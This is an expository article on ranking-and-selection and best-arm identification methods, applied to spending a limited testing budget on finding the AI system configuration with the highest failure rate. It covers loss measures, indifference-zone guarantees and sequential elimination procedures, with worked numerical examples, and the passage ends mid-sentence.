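# Ranking-and-selection procedures and optimal computing budget allocation

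## The problem of selecting from noisy measurements

Ranking and selection is a branch of statistics and operations research concerned with picking the best of a finite set of candidates using only noisy measurements. The candidates may be crop varieties, drug treatments, simulated factory layouts or, more recently, AI models. The best candidate is normally the one with the highest average outcome. Each measurement uses resources, so the experimenter has to decide how many to take, how to divide them among the candidates, and which candidate to select at the end.

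An organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour has the same problem. It may want to know which of several models, or which of several configurations of one model with different tools and safeguards, fails most often. It can pay for only a limited number of test attempts, and a system that fails on one attempt may pass on the next.

Suppose there are k candidates, and candidate i has an unknown mean μᵢ. One run of candidate i gives an observation with mean μᵢ and variance σᵢ², independent of all other runs. After nᵢ runs the sample mean has variance σᵢ²/nᵢ, so halving its typical error takes four times as many runs. When sampling ends, the experimenter picks one candidate, hoping it has the largest μᵢ. Hong, Fan and Luo (2021) point out in *Review on ranking and selection* that being certain of this would take infinitely many runs. Every procedure therefore trades the size of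 the budget against the reliability of the choice.

For risk testing, an observation equals 1 when the system fails and 0 when it does not. The mean μᵢ is then a failure rate, and the candidate with the largest mean is the riskiest, so "best" in this literature's formulas means "riskiest" here. The same methods can minimise a quantity if its sign is reversed. In *Let's Do Ranking & Selection*, Nelson (2022) codes the cost of an inventory policy as a negative number so that a maximising program can handle it.

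### Allocation, stopping and selection

Any procedure consists of three rules, whose usual names are given in *Economics of Selection in Ranking & Selection* (Chick, Li and Hong, 2026). The allocation rule determines which candidate gets the next run. It can split runs equally, or it can use the results so far to send more runs to candidates that look close to the leader. The stopping rule ends sampling either after a preset number of runs or when the data meet some condition. The selection rule turns the data into a choice. Machine-learning papers divide the problem in the same way under slightly different names. *On the Complexity of Best-Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandit Models* (Kaufmann, Cappé and Garivier, 2014) uses the terms sampling rule, stopping rule and recommendation rule.

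Once the budget has run out, the experimenter can always select the candidate with the largest sample mean, and most procedures do. Hong and colleagues stress that the hard part is deciding how to divide the budget among the candidates.

### Fixed precision and fixed budget

Procedures fall into two main families according to what the experimenter pins down first. Write PCS for the probability of correct selection, the chance that the procedure names the true best candidate (there are other measures, some of which also count how far a wrong choice falls short). The two problems are then:

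- Fixed precision: use as few runs as possible, subject to PCS ≥ 1 − α for a chosen error probability α.
- Fixed budget: make PCS as large as possible, subject to n₁ + n₂ + … + nₖ ≤ N for a chosen total N.

Machine-learning authors call the fixed-precision design "fixed confidence". Its guarantee usually has to hold for every set of means in some class. That class must exclude near-ties, because no finite number of runs can reliably separate two candidates whose means are almost equal.

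Nelson works through an example of each type of procedure. In the fixed-precision example, four equipment designs are compared on time to failure, and the procedure must select, with 95% confidence, a design within 1,000 time units of the best. It runs each design 50 times to estimate the noise, then calculates how many more runs are needed. The final counts ranged from 625 to 1,244 runs per design, for a total of 3,447 that could not have been known before the first stage ended. In the fixed-budget example, five ways of staffing a project share exactly 500 runs. The procedure gave 190 runs to the candidate it selected and left another at the initial 20 that every candidate received. The total number of runs was known from the start, but the selection came with no confidence statement.

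*Large Deviations in Ranking and Selection* (2026) lists a third design, the economics of selection, which puts the cost of runs and the expected loss from a wrong choice on one scale, usually money, and minimises their sum. Chick and colleagues argue for it by asking whether α should be the same when an observation costs a hundredth of a cent as when it costs $100,000. They simulated five candidates while raising the price of an observation from 1/16 to 64 units. A fixed-precision procedure took the same number of observations at every price. A fixed-budget procedure spent the same amount throughout, so it took fewer observations as the price rose. Their own procedures also took fewer observations as the price rose and made more errors as a result, but no procedure had the lowest total cost in every configuration.

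The complaint is fair, but the remedy requires a figure for the loss from naming the wrong system as the riskiest, and it is hard to see where an AI evaluator would get one. A budget, such as a sum of money or a period of access to a model before release, is much easier to state. That makes a fixed-budget design the natural choice for most risk testing, although it gives up a guarantee.

### From field trials to simulation and machine learning

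Research on ranking and selection began with dissatisfaction with tests of equal means. In the 1940s, agricultural and medical researchers commonly tested whether several grains had the same mean yield, or several drugs the same mean effect. In *A Multiple Decision Procedure for Certain Problems in the Analysis of Variance*, Paulson (1949) raised the question of what to do when such a test rejects equality. Milton and Rizvi later restated the problem, saying that a test of equality is often inadequate when the experimenter's goal is to identify the best drug or fertiliser.

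Fu and Henderson (2017) write in *History of Seeking Better Solutions, aka Simulation Optimization* that Paulson suggested several kinds of guarantee an experimenter might want but no practical sampling rule to secure them. Robert Bechhofer in 1954 and Shanti Gupta in 1956 supplied the first provable guarantees, which is probably why the field treats them as its founders. Bechhofer's simplest procedure takes the same fixed number of observations from every candidate and picks the one with the largest sample mean. Its guarantee applies when the best candidate leads by a stated margin. Gupta's approach returns a subset of the candidates that contains the best one with a stated probability.

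A field trial takes a season, so experimenters worked in batches, and the early procedures had only one or a few stages. Computer simulation gradually removed that constraint. Fu and Henderson find that simulation researchers recommended selection methods as early as 1963, arguing that it was pointless to test whether designs were equal when everyone knew they differed. The methods were not widely used until much later, partly because the older procedures could handle only about ten candidates within a reasonable budget. From the 1990s, cheap computing let researchers generate runs quickly and one at a time, so a procedure could revise its allocation after every result. Optimal computing budget allocation, a family of rules for dividing a fixed budget, dates from this period.

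Machine learning developed its own version in parallel, called best-arm identification after the "arms" of slot machines. Kaufmann and colleagues trace it to the same work of the 1950s and to a 1964 procedure of Paulson's that discards losing candidates one after another, an idea machine-learning researchers later used for bounded outcomes. Yet Fu and Henderson saw little exchange between the two communities. Ranking and selection typically assumes normally distributed outcomes with unknown variances, whereas best-arm identification assumes outcomes that are bounded or sub-Gaussian (with tails no heavier than those of some normal distribution). Pass/fail results lie between 0 and 1, so they satisfy the machine-learning assumption exactly, but they satisfy the normal one only approximately, when averaged over many runs.

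### Why maximising reward is a different problem

Best-arm identification grew out of the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a player chooses repeatedly among slot machines with unknown average payouts and wants the largest total winnings. In best-arm identification, the goal is instead to find the machine with the highest average payout. Bandit algorithms are well developed and can be applied to a set of AI systems by counting each failure as a win, but they are designed to maximize the number of failures observed during testing rather than to identify the system that fails most often.

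*Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits* (Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz, 2008) explains the difference with two kinds of trial. In a trial of treatments for a severe disease, each patient who gets the worse treatment suffers for it, so losses during the trial count. When a cosmetics company tests several formulas for a cream before selling any, only the quality of the formula it finally sells matters. The disease trial should keep cumulative regret small, which is the sum over all n runs of the gap between the best mean and the mean of the candidate sampled. The cream trial should keep simple regret small, which is the gap between the best mean and the mean of the candidate selected at the end. Safety testing in a sandbox resembles the cream trial because a run on a safe configuration uses about as much of the budget as a run on a dangerous one, and neither harms anybody.

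The two goals conflict. Bubeck and colleagues prove that if a strategy guarantees cumulative regret of at most a constant times ε(n), then for pass/fail outcomes with three or more distinct means, none equal to 1, some ordering of the candidates makes its expected simple regret at least

(Δ/2) · e^(−D·ε(n)),

where Δ is the gap between the best candidate and the next best and D is a constant that depends on the problem. Good bandit algorithms achieve ε(n) = ln n, and putting that into the formula gives a simple regret that shrinks no faster than a power of n. An equal split, crude as it is, makes simple regret shrink exponentially. The reason is that a good bandit player samples inferior-looking candidates only about ln n times, so an unlucky start for the true best candidate can go uncorrected for a long while.

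This theorem applies to large n. The same paper shows, by theory and by simulation, that bandit strategies can beat the equal split when n is small or moderate, so borrowing from bandit algorithms may still help on a tight budget. But the theorem does mean we can't assume that an algorithm with excellent cumulative regret will also be excellent at selection.

### What a run costs

Noisy measurements are a problem mainly because runs cost money. *Valid Best-Model Identification for LLM Evaluation via Low-Rank Factorization* (Tolochinsky, Tenzer and Romano, 2026) proposes PULSE, a method for finding the best language model within a fixed number of calls, and cites two examples of evaluation costs. One evaluation on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require web search and reasoning, can cost up to $2,829, and a comparison of 9 models on 9 benchmarks cost about $40,000.

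The GAIA figure, from *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026), is the extreme case, before any savings from caching; the median pass over GAIA's 165 tasks cost $140. The $40,000, reported in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025), paid for 21,730 agent runs, or about $1.84 each. But costs vary widely. On 50 software-repair tasks, Ndzomga reports costs from $0.08 to $32 per task, depending on the model and on the scaffold (the software around the model that handles its tools, memory and retries).

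The $40,000 covered only one run of each model and scaffold pairing on a benchmark. Tolochinsky and colleagues note that agents behave differently from one attempt to the next, so reliable estimates need repeated attempts, which multiply the cost. Newer figures are of the same order. *EarlyEval* (2026) puts a single pass over SWE-bench Multimodal, a software-engineering benchmark, at more than $2,200 for the most expensive of three frontier models. In the leaderboard data that *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) analyses, many combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark are missing because they cost too much to run.

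### A running example

Suppose an evaluator has five configurations of an AI system and can afford 2,000 runs, which would cost about $3,700 at the leaderboard's average price or about $34,000 at the price of the most expensive GAIA agent. The true failure rates, which the evaluator does not know, are 0.30 for A, 0.24 for B, 0.20 for C, 0.10 for D and 0.05 for E. The correct selection is A, which has the highest failure rate.

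The obvious plan is an equal split of 400 runs each. A pass/fail outcome with failure rate p has variance p(1 − p), so the difference between the observed rates of A and B has variance

(0.30 × 0.70 + 0.24 × 0.76) / 400 = 0.000981,

and a standard deviation of 0.0313. The true gap of 0.06 is 1.92 standard deviations. Under a normal approximation, B overtakes A with probability of about 2.8%. The same calculation for the other candidates gives:

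| Candidate | True failure rate | Gap from A | Standard deviation of the difference | Probability of overtaking A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.0313 | 2.8% |
| C | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.0304 | 0.05% |
| D | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.0274 | about 10⁻¹³ |
| E | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.0254 | below 10⁻²² |

(The approximation is unreliable that far into the tails, but the last two probabilities are negligible in any case.) The equal split therefore correctly identifies the riskiest configuration about 97% of the time, and nearly all of its errors are selections of B.

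That result depends heavily on the budget and the gap. With 1,000 runs in total, B overtakes A about 9% of the time, and with 500, about 17%. With 165 runs each, the size of one pass over GAIA, the figure is 11% if we treat the attempts as independent draws. If B's true rate were 0.27 instead of 0.24, the full 2,000 runs would still leave a 17% chance of error. The evaluator cannot tell beforehand which of these situations applies.

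The equal split is also wasteful. It gives D and E 800 of the 2,000 runs, far more than are needed to rule them out. With only 40 runs of D and 400 of A, the chance of D coming out ahead would still be below 1 in 10,000. If the evaluator knew that only A and B were in contention, giving them 1,000 runs each would reduce the error to 0.12%. But the evaluator has to use some of the 2,000 runs to learn that.

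## Measures of a good selection

In the example with five configurations, splitting 2,000 runs equally leads to selecting the riskiest, A, about 97% of the time. By this measure, selecting B, which fails at a rate of 0.24 against A's 0.30, is as much of an error as selecting E, which fails at 0.05. Researchers use three main measures of selection quality, which differ in how they treat mistakes.

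### Three loss functions

Let μ* be the largest true mean and D the candidate that the procedure selects. D is random because it depends on noisy runs. A loss function gives each possible selection a number, with zero for a perfect one. Eckman and Henderson (2018), in *Guarantees on the Probability of Good Selection*, build the measures from three of them:

- Incorrect selection: L₁ = 1 if μ_D ≠ μ*, and 0 otherwise.
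- Bad selection: L₂ = 1 if μ_D ≤ μ* − δ, and 0 otherwise, where δ is a tolerance that the experimenter chooses.
- Opportunity cost: L₃ = μ* − μ_D.

Writing E for the average over many repetitions of the procedure on the same candidates, the measures are

PCS = 1 − E[L₁], PGS = 1 − E[L₂], EOC = E[L₃].

The probability of good selection (PGS) is the chance that the selected candidate is less than δ below the best. The expected opportunity cost (EOC), or simple regret, is the selected candidate's average shortfall from the best. Machine-learning authors also have their own names for a PGS guarantee. Hong and colleagues give the name "probably approximately correct" selection, and *Dual-Directed Algorithm Design for Efficient Pure Exploration* (2023) uses "ε-best-arm identification".

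If the procedure selects candidate i with probability pᵢ, EOC is the sum of pᵢ(μ* − μᵢ). For the equal split, EOC is about 0.028 × 0.06 + 0.0005 × 0.10 = 0.0017, so the selected configuration's failure rate is on average 0.17 percentage points below A's.

A small EOC implies a high PGS. A bad selection has an opportunity cost of at least δ, so L₃ ≥ δ·L₂ in every case. Averaging both sides gives EOC ≥ δ(1 − PGS), or

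PGS ≥ 1 − EOC/δ.

This is Markov's inequality, and Eckman and Henderson credit its use here to Chick and Wu's *Selection Procedures with Frequentist Expected Opportunity Cost Bounds* (2005). The bound is exact only if every good selection is the best candidate and every bad one falls short of it by exactly δ. Otherwise it can be very loose. For example, with δ = 0.08, B counts as good, and the equal split makes a bad selection only about 0.05% of the time, while the bound is 2.1%.

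Bounding the expected opportunity cost (EOC) from the probability of good selection (PGS) is harder, because a high PGS doesn't limit how poor the remaining selections are. Failure rates can't differ by more than 1, so EOC is at most δ + (1 − PGS), but this bound is weak. With δ = 0.08 and a PGS of 95%, it is 0.13.

### When the measures disagree

Suppose one procedure's only mistake is selecting B, 5% of the time, and another's is selecting E, 2% of the time.

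| Only mistake | PCS | PGS with δ = 0.05 | PGS with δ = 0.08 | EOC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selects B 5% of the time | 95% | 95% | 100% | 0.003 |
| Selects E 2% of the time | 98% | 98% | 98% | 0.005 |

The procedure that sometimes selects E has the better PCS, and the one that sometimes selects B has the better EOC. Which has the better PGS depends on whether δ is above 0.06. *Expected Opportunity Cost Guarantees and Indifference Zone Selection Procedures* (Chick, 2003) gives a starker example, in which being wrong 99% of the time at $1 per mistake has an expected cost of $0.99, while being wrong 1% of the time at $1,000 per mistake has an expected cost of $10.

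Which measure suits a search for the riskiest AI system depends on what happens after the selection. Suppose the developer withholds the selected configuration and releases the other four, which all get equal use. If the developer withholds B by mistake, A is released in its place and causes 0.06 more failures per use than B would have. If the developer withholds E by mistake, the difference is 0.25. EOC measures this loss. But if the evaluator cares only about the worst released configuration, the two mistakes are equally bad, because both release A and raise the worst released failure rate from 0.24 to 0.30. PCS is then the right measure. If the aim is to report the failure rate of the worst configuration, EOC is better, because naming B understates that rate by 6 percentage points and naming E understates it by 25.

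For a general search, PGS or EOC seems the better default, because few evaluators would do thousands of runs to separate a failure rate of 0.300 from one of 0.299. Eckman and Henderson add that a simulation is an imprecise picture of reality, so its best candidate may not be the best in the real world. The same is true of a set of test items. The tolerance needs some thought when failures are rare. Rates of 0.001 and 0.0001 differ by less than a tenth of a percentage point, but the first is ten times the second, which could matter a great deal if each failure is severe.

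Another option is to call a candidate good if it ranks among the top few. Eckman and Henderson reject this because ranks don't show how far apart candidates are. For example, the second-riskiest of five configurations could fail almost as often as the riskiest, or hardly ever.

### Guarantees limited to clear-cut problems

Because of near-ties, Bechhofer's guarantee covers only problems in which the best candidate leads all others by at least δ:

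PCS ≥ 1 − α whenever the lead is at least δ.

Problems with a smaller lead form the indifference zone, named for the experimenter's supposed indifference to which of the close contenders is selected. Guaranteeing a correct selection outside this zone became the standard goal in ranking and selection. Eckman and Henderson argue that this is the wrong goal, and that procedures should instead guarantee a probability of good selection (PGS) of at least 1 − α for every set of means.

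Their main objection is that the standard guarantee does not apply in the indifference zone. If B's failure rate were 0.27 and δ were 0.05, a procedure could satisfy the guarantee and still select E, or never stop sampling. The evaluator also cannot check whether the guarantee applies, because the true lead is unknown. Close contenders become more likely as the number of candidates grows.

They also object that δ in the standard guarantee only determines which problems the guarantee covers, whereas in a PGS guarantee it is the largest shortfall the evaluator will accept. An evaluator who would accept a shortfall of 0.05 may therefore set δ = 0.01 to make the standard guarantee more likely to apply, which requires many more runs.

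A PGS guarantee implies the standard one, because when the lead is at least δ the only good candidate is the best. It is tempting to think that the reverse also holds. If a procedure can find the best candidate when every rival is δ worse, surely extra good candidates only make a good selection easier. In a longer companion paper, *Fixed-Confidence, Fixed-Tolerance Guarantees for Selection-of-the-Best Procedures* (2018), Eckman and Henderson disprove this with a deliberately perverse procedure for three or more candidates with normal outcomes and a known common variance:

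1. Take n runs of every candidate.
2. If the highest sample mean beats the second highest by more than r standard deviations of their difference, select the leader.
3. Otherwise, ignore the top two and select one of the remaining candidates at random.

The procedure uses an n large enough that a candidate with a true lead of δ clears the threshold with probability at least 1 − α, so the standard guarantee holds. But if two candidates tie for best and all the others trail by more than δ, then with r = 2 the tied pair's sample means stay within the threshold of each other about 95% of the time, and when they do, the procedure picks a bad candidate. Raising r and moving the bad candidates further away brings the probability of a bad selection arbitrarily close to 1.

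Nobody would use this procedure, but it shows that a PGS guarantee needs its own proof. For procedures that select the candidate with the highest estimate, the guarantee for clear-cut problems implies a PGS guarantee if changing one candidate's true mean does not affect the joint distribution of the other candidates' estimates. Any problem becomes clear-cut if we lower the true mean of every good candidate except the best to exactly δ below the best. In the altered problem, the best candidate beats all its rivals with probability at least 1 − α, so it beats the candidates that were originally bad with at least that probability. Under the condition, the probability that it beats all those bad candidates is the same in the original problem, and whenever it does so there, the selection is good.

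The condition holds if the procedure samples candidates independently and never drops any early. It typically fails for procedures that eliminate weak candidates, because one candidate's results then affect how many runs the others get. For these procedures, Eckman and Henderson offer a different condition, from Hayter, which requires that raising one candidate's true mean never makes another candidate more likely to win. This condition can fail too. Suppose a procedure tests three candidates briefly, drops the lowest scorer and then tests the other two at length. Improving the worst candidate makes it more likely that the best one is eliminated in the brief round, and then the middle candidate wins. Eckman and Henderson also report that the published PGS proofs for two well-known elimination procedures are wrong. The procedures may still have the property, but an evaluator shouldn't assume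 that they do.

EOC avoids the problem with near-ties, because a wrong choice between two nearly equal candidates is likely but loses almost nothing. As the gap between their means widens, a wrong choice loses more but becomes very unlikely. The expected loss peaks at a gap of about 0.75 standard deviations of the difference in sample means, where it equals 0.17 standard deviations. Chick gave what he believed to be the first guarantee on EOC that holds for all sets of means, with no indifference zone.

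For two pass/fail candidates with 400 runs each, that standard deviation is at most 0.0354, so under a normal approximation the EOC is at most 0.006, whatever the true failure rates. Chick bounds the loss for k candidates by adding up the expected losses from comparing the best candidate with each rival. For five configurations and 2,000 runs in total, the EOC is therefore at most 0.024. This guarantee is modest, but it holds for any true failure rates, which no PCS guarantee from the same runs could do.

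### Guarantees for every problem and guarantees on average

The guarantees so far are frequentist. They treat the true means as fixed and the selection as random, and they must hold for every problem in the stated set. A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the possible means, and uses the runs to update it. It can then give a probability for a particular candidate, such as a 96% probability, given the data, that A is within δ of the riskiest. A Bayesian guarantee limits the average error over the prior, so a procedure can meet it despite doing badly on some problems if it does well enough on the rest.

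The number of runs needed depends heavily on whether the guarantee is frequentist or Bayesian. A frequentist procedure that must separate the top two candidates needs a number of runs roughly proportional to 1/g², where g is the gap between them. If the prior puts any appreciable probability on gaps near zero, the average of 1/g² is infinite. *Fixed Confidence Best Arm Identification in the Bayesian Setting* (2024) uses this to show that standard frequentist algorithms can perform arbitrarily badly in the Bayesian setting, because they spend too many runs on near-ties. A Bayesian procedure can give up on near-ties and count the resulting mistakes toward its permitted error probability α, but its expected number of runs must still grow at least in proportion to 1/α as α shrinks. *Bayesian Fixed-Confidence Best-Arm Identification with Abstention* (2026) lets the procedure decline to answer,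 and a limit that applies only on average allows it to save its abstentions for the hardest problems.

Bayesian methods also let the evaluator recalculate the probability after every run and stop when it is high enough, whereas checking the data repeatedly can invalidate a frequentist guarantee. *New Developments in Ranking and Selection* (Branke, Chick and Schmidt, 2005) compared many combinations of allocation and stopping rules on simulated normal data. A rule that stopped once a Bayesian bound on EOC fell below a target achieved its intended quality most reliably and was typically the most efficient. Rules based on PGS sometimes did better on randomly generated problems but were hard to calibrate to a desired error level.

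An evaluator who has tested dozens of similar models could base a prior on their failure rates. With a new kind of system, there is little evidence for choosing a prior, and an average over hypothetical problems gives little assurance about the five configurations being tested.

### Letting costs determine the error level

PCS, PGS and EOC all leave the evaluator to decide how much error is acceptable or how much to spend. Under the economics of selection, both follow from minimising the cost of runs plus EOC. Chick and colleagues illustrate this with a choice between a candidate with unknown mean θ and an alternative known to be worth exactly 0. A run of the unknown candidate costs c and has a standard deviation of 100,000. The prior for θ is normal with mean 0 and carries as much information as five runs. Choosing without any data would lose 17,841 on average, and after τ runs the expected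 total cost is

cτ + 17,841 × (1 − √(τ/(τ + 5))).

When each run costs c = 1, the best choice is 207 runs, with a total cost of 418.6 split almost equally between sampling and expected loss. When c falls to 1/8, the best choice is 594 runs, and the total cost drops to 148.9. Averaged over the prior, the chance of a wrong selection is about 4.9% at c = 1 and 2.9% at c = 1/8. These error rates result from the cost per run and are not set in advance. If the procedure can stop early when the answer looks clear, it needs only 119 runs on average at c = 1, and the total cost falls to about 195.

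The averages include some high error rates. If θ is 2,000, the 207-run design makes the wrong choice 39% of the time. Reducing that to 5% would take nearly 6,800 runs, which isn't worthwhile when the expected loss from the mistakes is only about 770. Chick and colleagues also give a frequentist version that minimises the total cost for the least favourable value of θ. It takes 416 runs, about twice as many, and still makes the wrong choice 23% of the time at that value.

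Measuring the loss from a wrong selection in the same unit as the cost of runs is harder outside commerce. For clinical trials, Chick and colleagues suggest using an official conversion from years of healthy life to money, or counting the patients who get the worse treatment during and after the trial. A company testing a customer-service agent could similarly estimate the loss by multiplying the gap in failure rates by the expected number of conversations and the average refund.

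For rare, severe harms to outsiders, no such figure is available, and estimates could easily differ by a factor of 100. In the example above, the best number of runs grows roughly with the square root of the loss per mistake, so a 100-fold difference in the estimated loss would change the recommended number of runs by a factor of about ten.

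## Indifference-zone procedures

Indifference-zone procedures let an evaluator who can't quantify the loss from a wrong selection choose an error probability α and work out how many runs it requires. They are the oldest fixed-precision methods in the field, and they differ from one another mainly in how much they use the results of earlier runs as sampling proceeds.

### Why near-ties rule out a guarantee

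A procedure with a fixed number of runs cannot guarantee a probability of correct selection (PCS) of 95% for every pair of unequal means. Suppose it compares candidates A and B, and let β(g) be the probability that it selects A when A's mean exceeds B's by g, with g negative if B is ahead. The guarantee would require β(g) ≥ 0.95 for every positive g and β(g) ≤ 0.05 for every negative g. But a tiny change in the means barely changes the distribution of the data, so β is continuous and can't jump from 0.05 to 0.95 at zero. If the procedure treats A and B alike, β(0) = 0.5, so its PCS is close to 50% when the means are nearly equal.

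Hong and colleagues make this argument in terms of hypothesis tests, where β is the power function. An indifference zone removes the conflict because the probability can rise from 0.05 to 0.95 over the whole interval from −δ to δ, and more runs make the rise steeper.

### One stage: Bechhofer

Bechhofer's procedure of 1954 assumes that runs are independent and normally distributed, with a known variance σ² that is the same for every candidate. It takes

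n = 2h²σ²/δ²

runs of each candidate, rounded up, and selects the largest sample mean. Kim and Nelson (2003), in *Selecting the Best System*, derive the formula as follows. The best candidate loses only if some rival's sample mean overtakes its own. The difference between two sample means has a standard deviation of σ√(2/n), so a true lead of δ is worth δ/(σ√(2/n)) standard deviations. The formula for n makes this ratio equal to h. The best candidate then wins if k − 1 standard normal variables, one per rival, all stay below h. These variables have a correlation of 1/2 with each other because every comparison involves the best candidate's luck. The constant h is the level that their maximum stays below with probability 1 − α.

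The guarantee is exact when every other system is worse than the best by exactly δ. This is the least favourable configuration, and any other configuration in which the best system is better than the rest by at least δ gives a higher PCS.

For the five configurations, with 95% confidence and δ = 0.06, h is about 2.16. The largest variance a pass/fail outcome can have is 0.25, and using it for σ² gives

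n = 2 × 2.16² × 0.25 / 0.06² = 648

runs per configuration, or 3,240 in total. The evaluator has 2,000. Halving δ would quadruple the requirement.

### Two stages: Rinott

The right number of runs depends on the variance, so no single-stage procedure can give the guarantee when the variances are unknown. Rinott's procedure of 1978 therefore begins with a pilot stage of n₀ runs per candidate. If candidate i has a pilot variance of Sᵢ², its total number of runs is

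Nᵢ = max{n₀, h_R²Sᵢ²/δ²},

again rounded up. The procedure then selects the largest overall sample mean. The constant h_R² takes the place of 2h² and is larger, because the pilot variances are themselves uncertain. In Nelson's example with four equipment designs and 50 pilot runs each, the reported run counts imply an h_R² of about 9.8. With known variances, 2h² would be about 8.5, so not knowing them costs roughly 15% more runs.

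Rinott's procedure saves runs when variances are unequal. If the evaluator knew the true variances in the running example, the formula with 2h² would give 545 runs of A, 473 of B, 415 of C, 234 of D and 124 of E, a total of 1,791. A 15% penalty would raise the total to about 2,060, much less than Bechhofer's 3,240.

The pilot stage can underestimate variance when failures are rare. A configuration that fails 2% of the time has a 36% chance of passing all 50 pilot runs. Its pilot variance is then zero, so the formula assigns it no more runs. Procedures built for pass/fail data avoid this problem. Rinott's procedure also does not use the pilot means, so a configuration that performs very poorly in the pilot still receives its full quota of runs.

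### Elimination: Paulson, then Kim and Nelson

Paulson's 1964 procedure takes one run of each surviving candidate at a time and drops any candidate that has fallen too far behind. The permitted shortfall is large at first, when sample means are unreliable, and shrinks to zero. The best candidate could fall too far behind by chance at any of hundreds of checks, so Paulson's proof covers them all at once by using a bound on the chance that a random walk with a downward drift ever rises above a given height. He sets the permitted shortfall so that each of the k − 1 rivals has at most an α/(k − 1) chance of ever eliminating the best candidate, which keeps the total chance at or below α.

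Paulson assumed a known common variance. Kim and Nelson (2001), in *A fully sequential procedure for indifference-zone selection in simulation*, extended the method to unknown and unequal variances:

1. Take n₀ runs of every candidate. For each pair i and j, subtract j's first run from i's first run, j's second from i's second and so on, and let S²ᵢⱼ be the sample variance of these n₀ differences.
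2. Calculate h² = (n₀ − 1) × [(2α/(k − 1))^(−2/(n₀ − 1)) − 1].
3. When each survivor has had n runs, calculate the permitted shortfall for each surviving pair, Wᵢⱼ(n) = max{0, (δ/2) × (h²S²ᵢⱼ/(δ²n) − 1)}. Eliminate i if its sample mean is more than Wᵢⱼ(n) below that of any surviving j.
4. If one candidate is left, select it. Otherwise take one more run of each survivor and return to step 3.

With k = 5, α = 0.05 and n₀ = 50, h² is 7.96. Suppose that in the pilot A fails 15 times and D fails 5 times, and that in two of the 50 pairs both fail. The difference is then +1 in 13 pairs, −1 in 3 and 0 in the other 34, so S² = 0.286. With δ = 0.06, the permitted shortfall is

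W(n) = 18.96/n − 0.03.

At n = 50, W is 0.35. D trails A by 0.20, which is less than W, so D survives. If the observed gap stays near 0.20, D remains at n = 82, when W is 0.201, and is eliminated at n = 83, when W is 0.198.

The same calculation with the true variances and gaps removes E after about 61 runs, D after 87, C after 189 and B after 290. The total is about 920 runs, less than half the budget. This is only the expected path, though. The shortfall permitted between A and B doesn't reach zero until each has had about 868 runs, and an unlucky sequence could push the total past 3,000. *Simulation Strategies for an Efficient Local Search to solve Stochastic Scheduling Problems* (2026) lists the lack of a preset maximum as a drawback of indifference-zone methods compared with optimal computing budget allocation.

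The proof for Kim and Nelson's procedure also assumes normal outcomes. Averaging runs in batches makes pass/fail data more nearly normal, but then the procedure can eliminate candidates only at the end of a batch. The procedure also has no proven guarantee inside the indifference zone, because Eckman and Henderson found that the published proofs of probability of good selection (PGS) were wrong for two elimination procedures, including this one. *Fully Sequential Ranking and Selection Procedures with PAC Guarantee* (Zhong and Hong, 2018) modifies Paulson's procedure to guarantee selecting a candidate within δ of the best, with the specified probability, for any set of means.

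### Where the extra runs go

These procedures usually make far fewer errors than α allows, so they take more runs than necessary. With Bechhofer's 648 runs per configuration, the chance of missing A in the running example is about 0.7%, although the evaluator was willing to accept 5%. Bechhofer's formula assumes that all four rivals trail A by exactly 0.06 and have the largest possible variance, but only B is that close.

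Toscano-Palmerin and Frazier (2015), in *Asymptotic Validity of the Bayes-Inspired Indifference Zone Procedure*, report Wang and Kim's earlier ranking of the causes. The gap between the worst case and a typical case usually matters most. It can't be removed entirely, because the guarantee has to hold in the worst case too. The second cause is Bonferroni's inequality, which bounds the chance that at least one of several errors occurs by the sum of their separate chances. The sum is too high when the errors overlap. If A has an unlucky run of passes, it may fall behind B and C together, and the inequality counts that as two errors. With five candidates, using Bonferroni's inequality to set Bechhofer's constant would add only about 8% to the number of runs, but the waste becomes serious with hundreds of candidates.

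Frazier (2014), in *A Fully Sequential Elimination Procedure for Indifference-Zone Ranking and Selection*, avoids the inequality by scoring all the candidates together. If they share a known variance σ² and Yᵢ is the sum of candidate i's outcomes so far, its score is

qᵢ = exp(δYᵢ/σ²) / Σⱼ exp(δYⱼ/σ²),

where the sum runs over the survivors. The score has a Bayesian meaning. If one candidate led all the others by exactly δ, and each was equally likely to be that one, qᵢ would be the probability that it is candidate i. The procedure stops when some score reaches a threshold P, which starts at 1 − α. It eliminates a candidate whose score falls to c = 1 − (1 − α)^(1/(k − 1)) or below, and then raises P by dividing it by one minus the eliminated candidate's score.

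Suppose the five configurations, A to E, have failed 30, 24, 20, 10 and 5 times in 100 runs each, with σ² = 0.25 and δ = 0.06. Their scores are 0.747 for A, 0.177 for B, 0.068 for C, 0.006 for D and 0.002 for E, and c is 0.013. D and E score below c, so the procedure eliminates E and then D, which raises P from 0.950 to 0.958. A's score among the remaining three is 0.753, which is below P, so sampling continues.

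In the worst case, the idealised version that monitors the scores continuously has a PCS of exactly 1 − α, the lowest the guarantee allows. Frazier's proof for separate runs requires normal outcomes and known variances that are either equal or related in an artificial way. Toscano-Palmerin and Frazier extend it to non-normal outcomes with any known, finite variances, but only in the limit as δ goes to zero. In their simulations with 100 candidates, the procedure missed its 90% target when the best candidate had 100 times the variance of the others and the pilot had only 15 runs. They chose this example to be difficult, but risk testing could easily produce something similar, because a configuration that fails 10% of the time has about 90 times the variance of one that fails 0.1% of the time. They recommend a larger pilot, of 100 runs when the variances are unknown.

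Wang, Wan and Chen (2023), in *Bonferroni-Free and Indifference-Zone-Flexible Sequential Elimination Procedures for Ranking and Selection*, test for each candidate the hypothesis that it is the best, and eliminate the candidate when a likelihood ratio falls below α. The procedure can eliminate the best candidate only by rejecting the one true hypothesis, so it doesn't need to divide α among the comparisons. Supplying a δ is optional.

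### Doing without δ

The continuity argument applies to procedures with a limit on the number of runs. *Indifference-Zone-Free Selection of the Best* (Fan, Hong and Nelson, 2016) avoids it by removing the limit. The accumulated difference between two candidates grows in proportion to the number of runs, n, if their means differ, but stays within about √(n log log n) if their means are equal. If a boundary grows faster than √(n log log n) but slower than n, the accumulated difference will eventually cross it when the means differ and will probably never cross it when they are equal.

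Their version for general outcomes works in units of t = n/S²ᵢⱼ, where S²ᵢⱼ is the latest estimate of the variance of the difference. It eliminates i when t times the amount by which i's sample mean trails j's reaches

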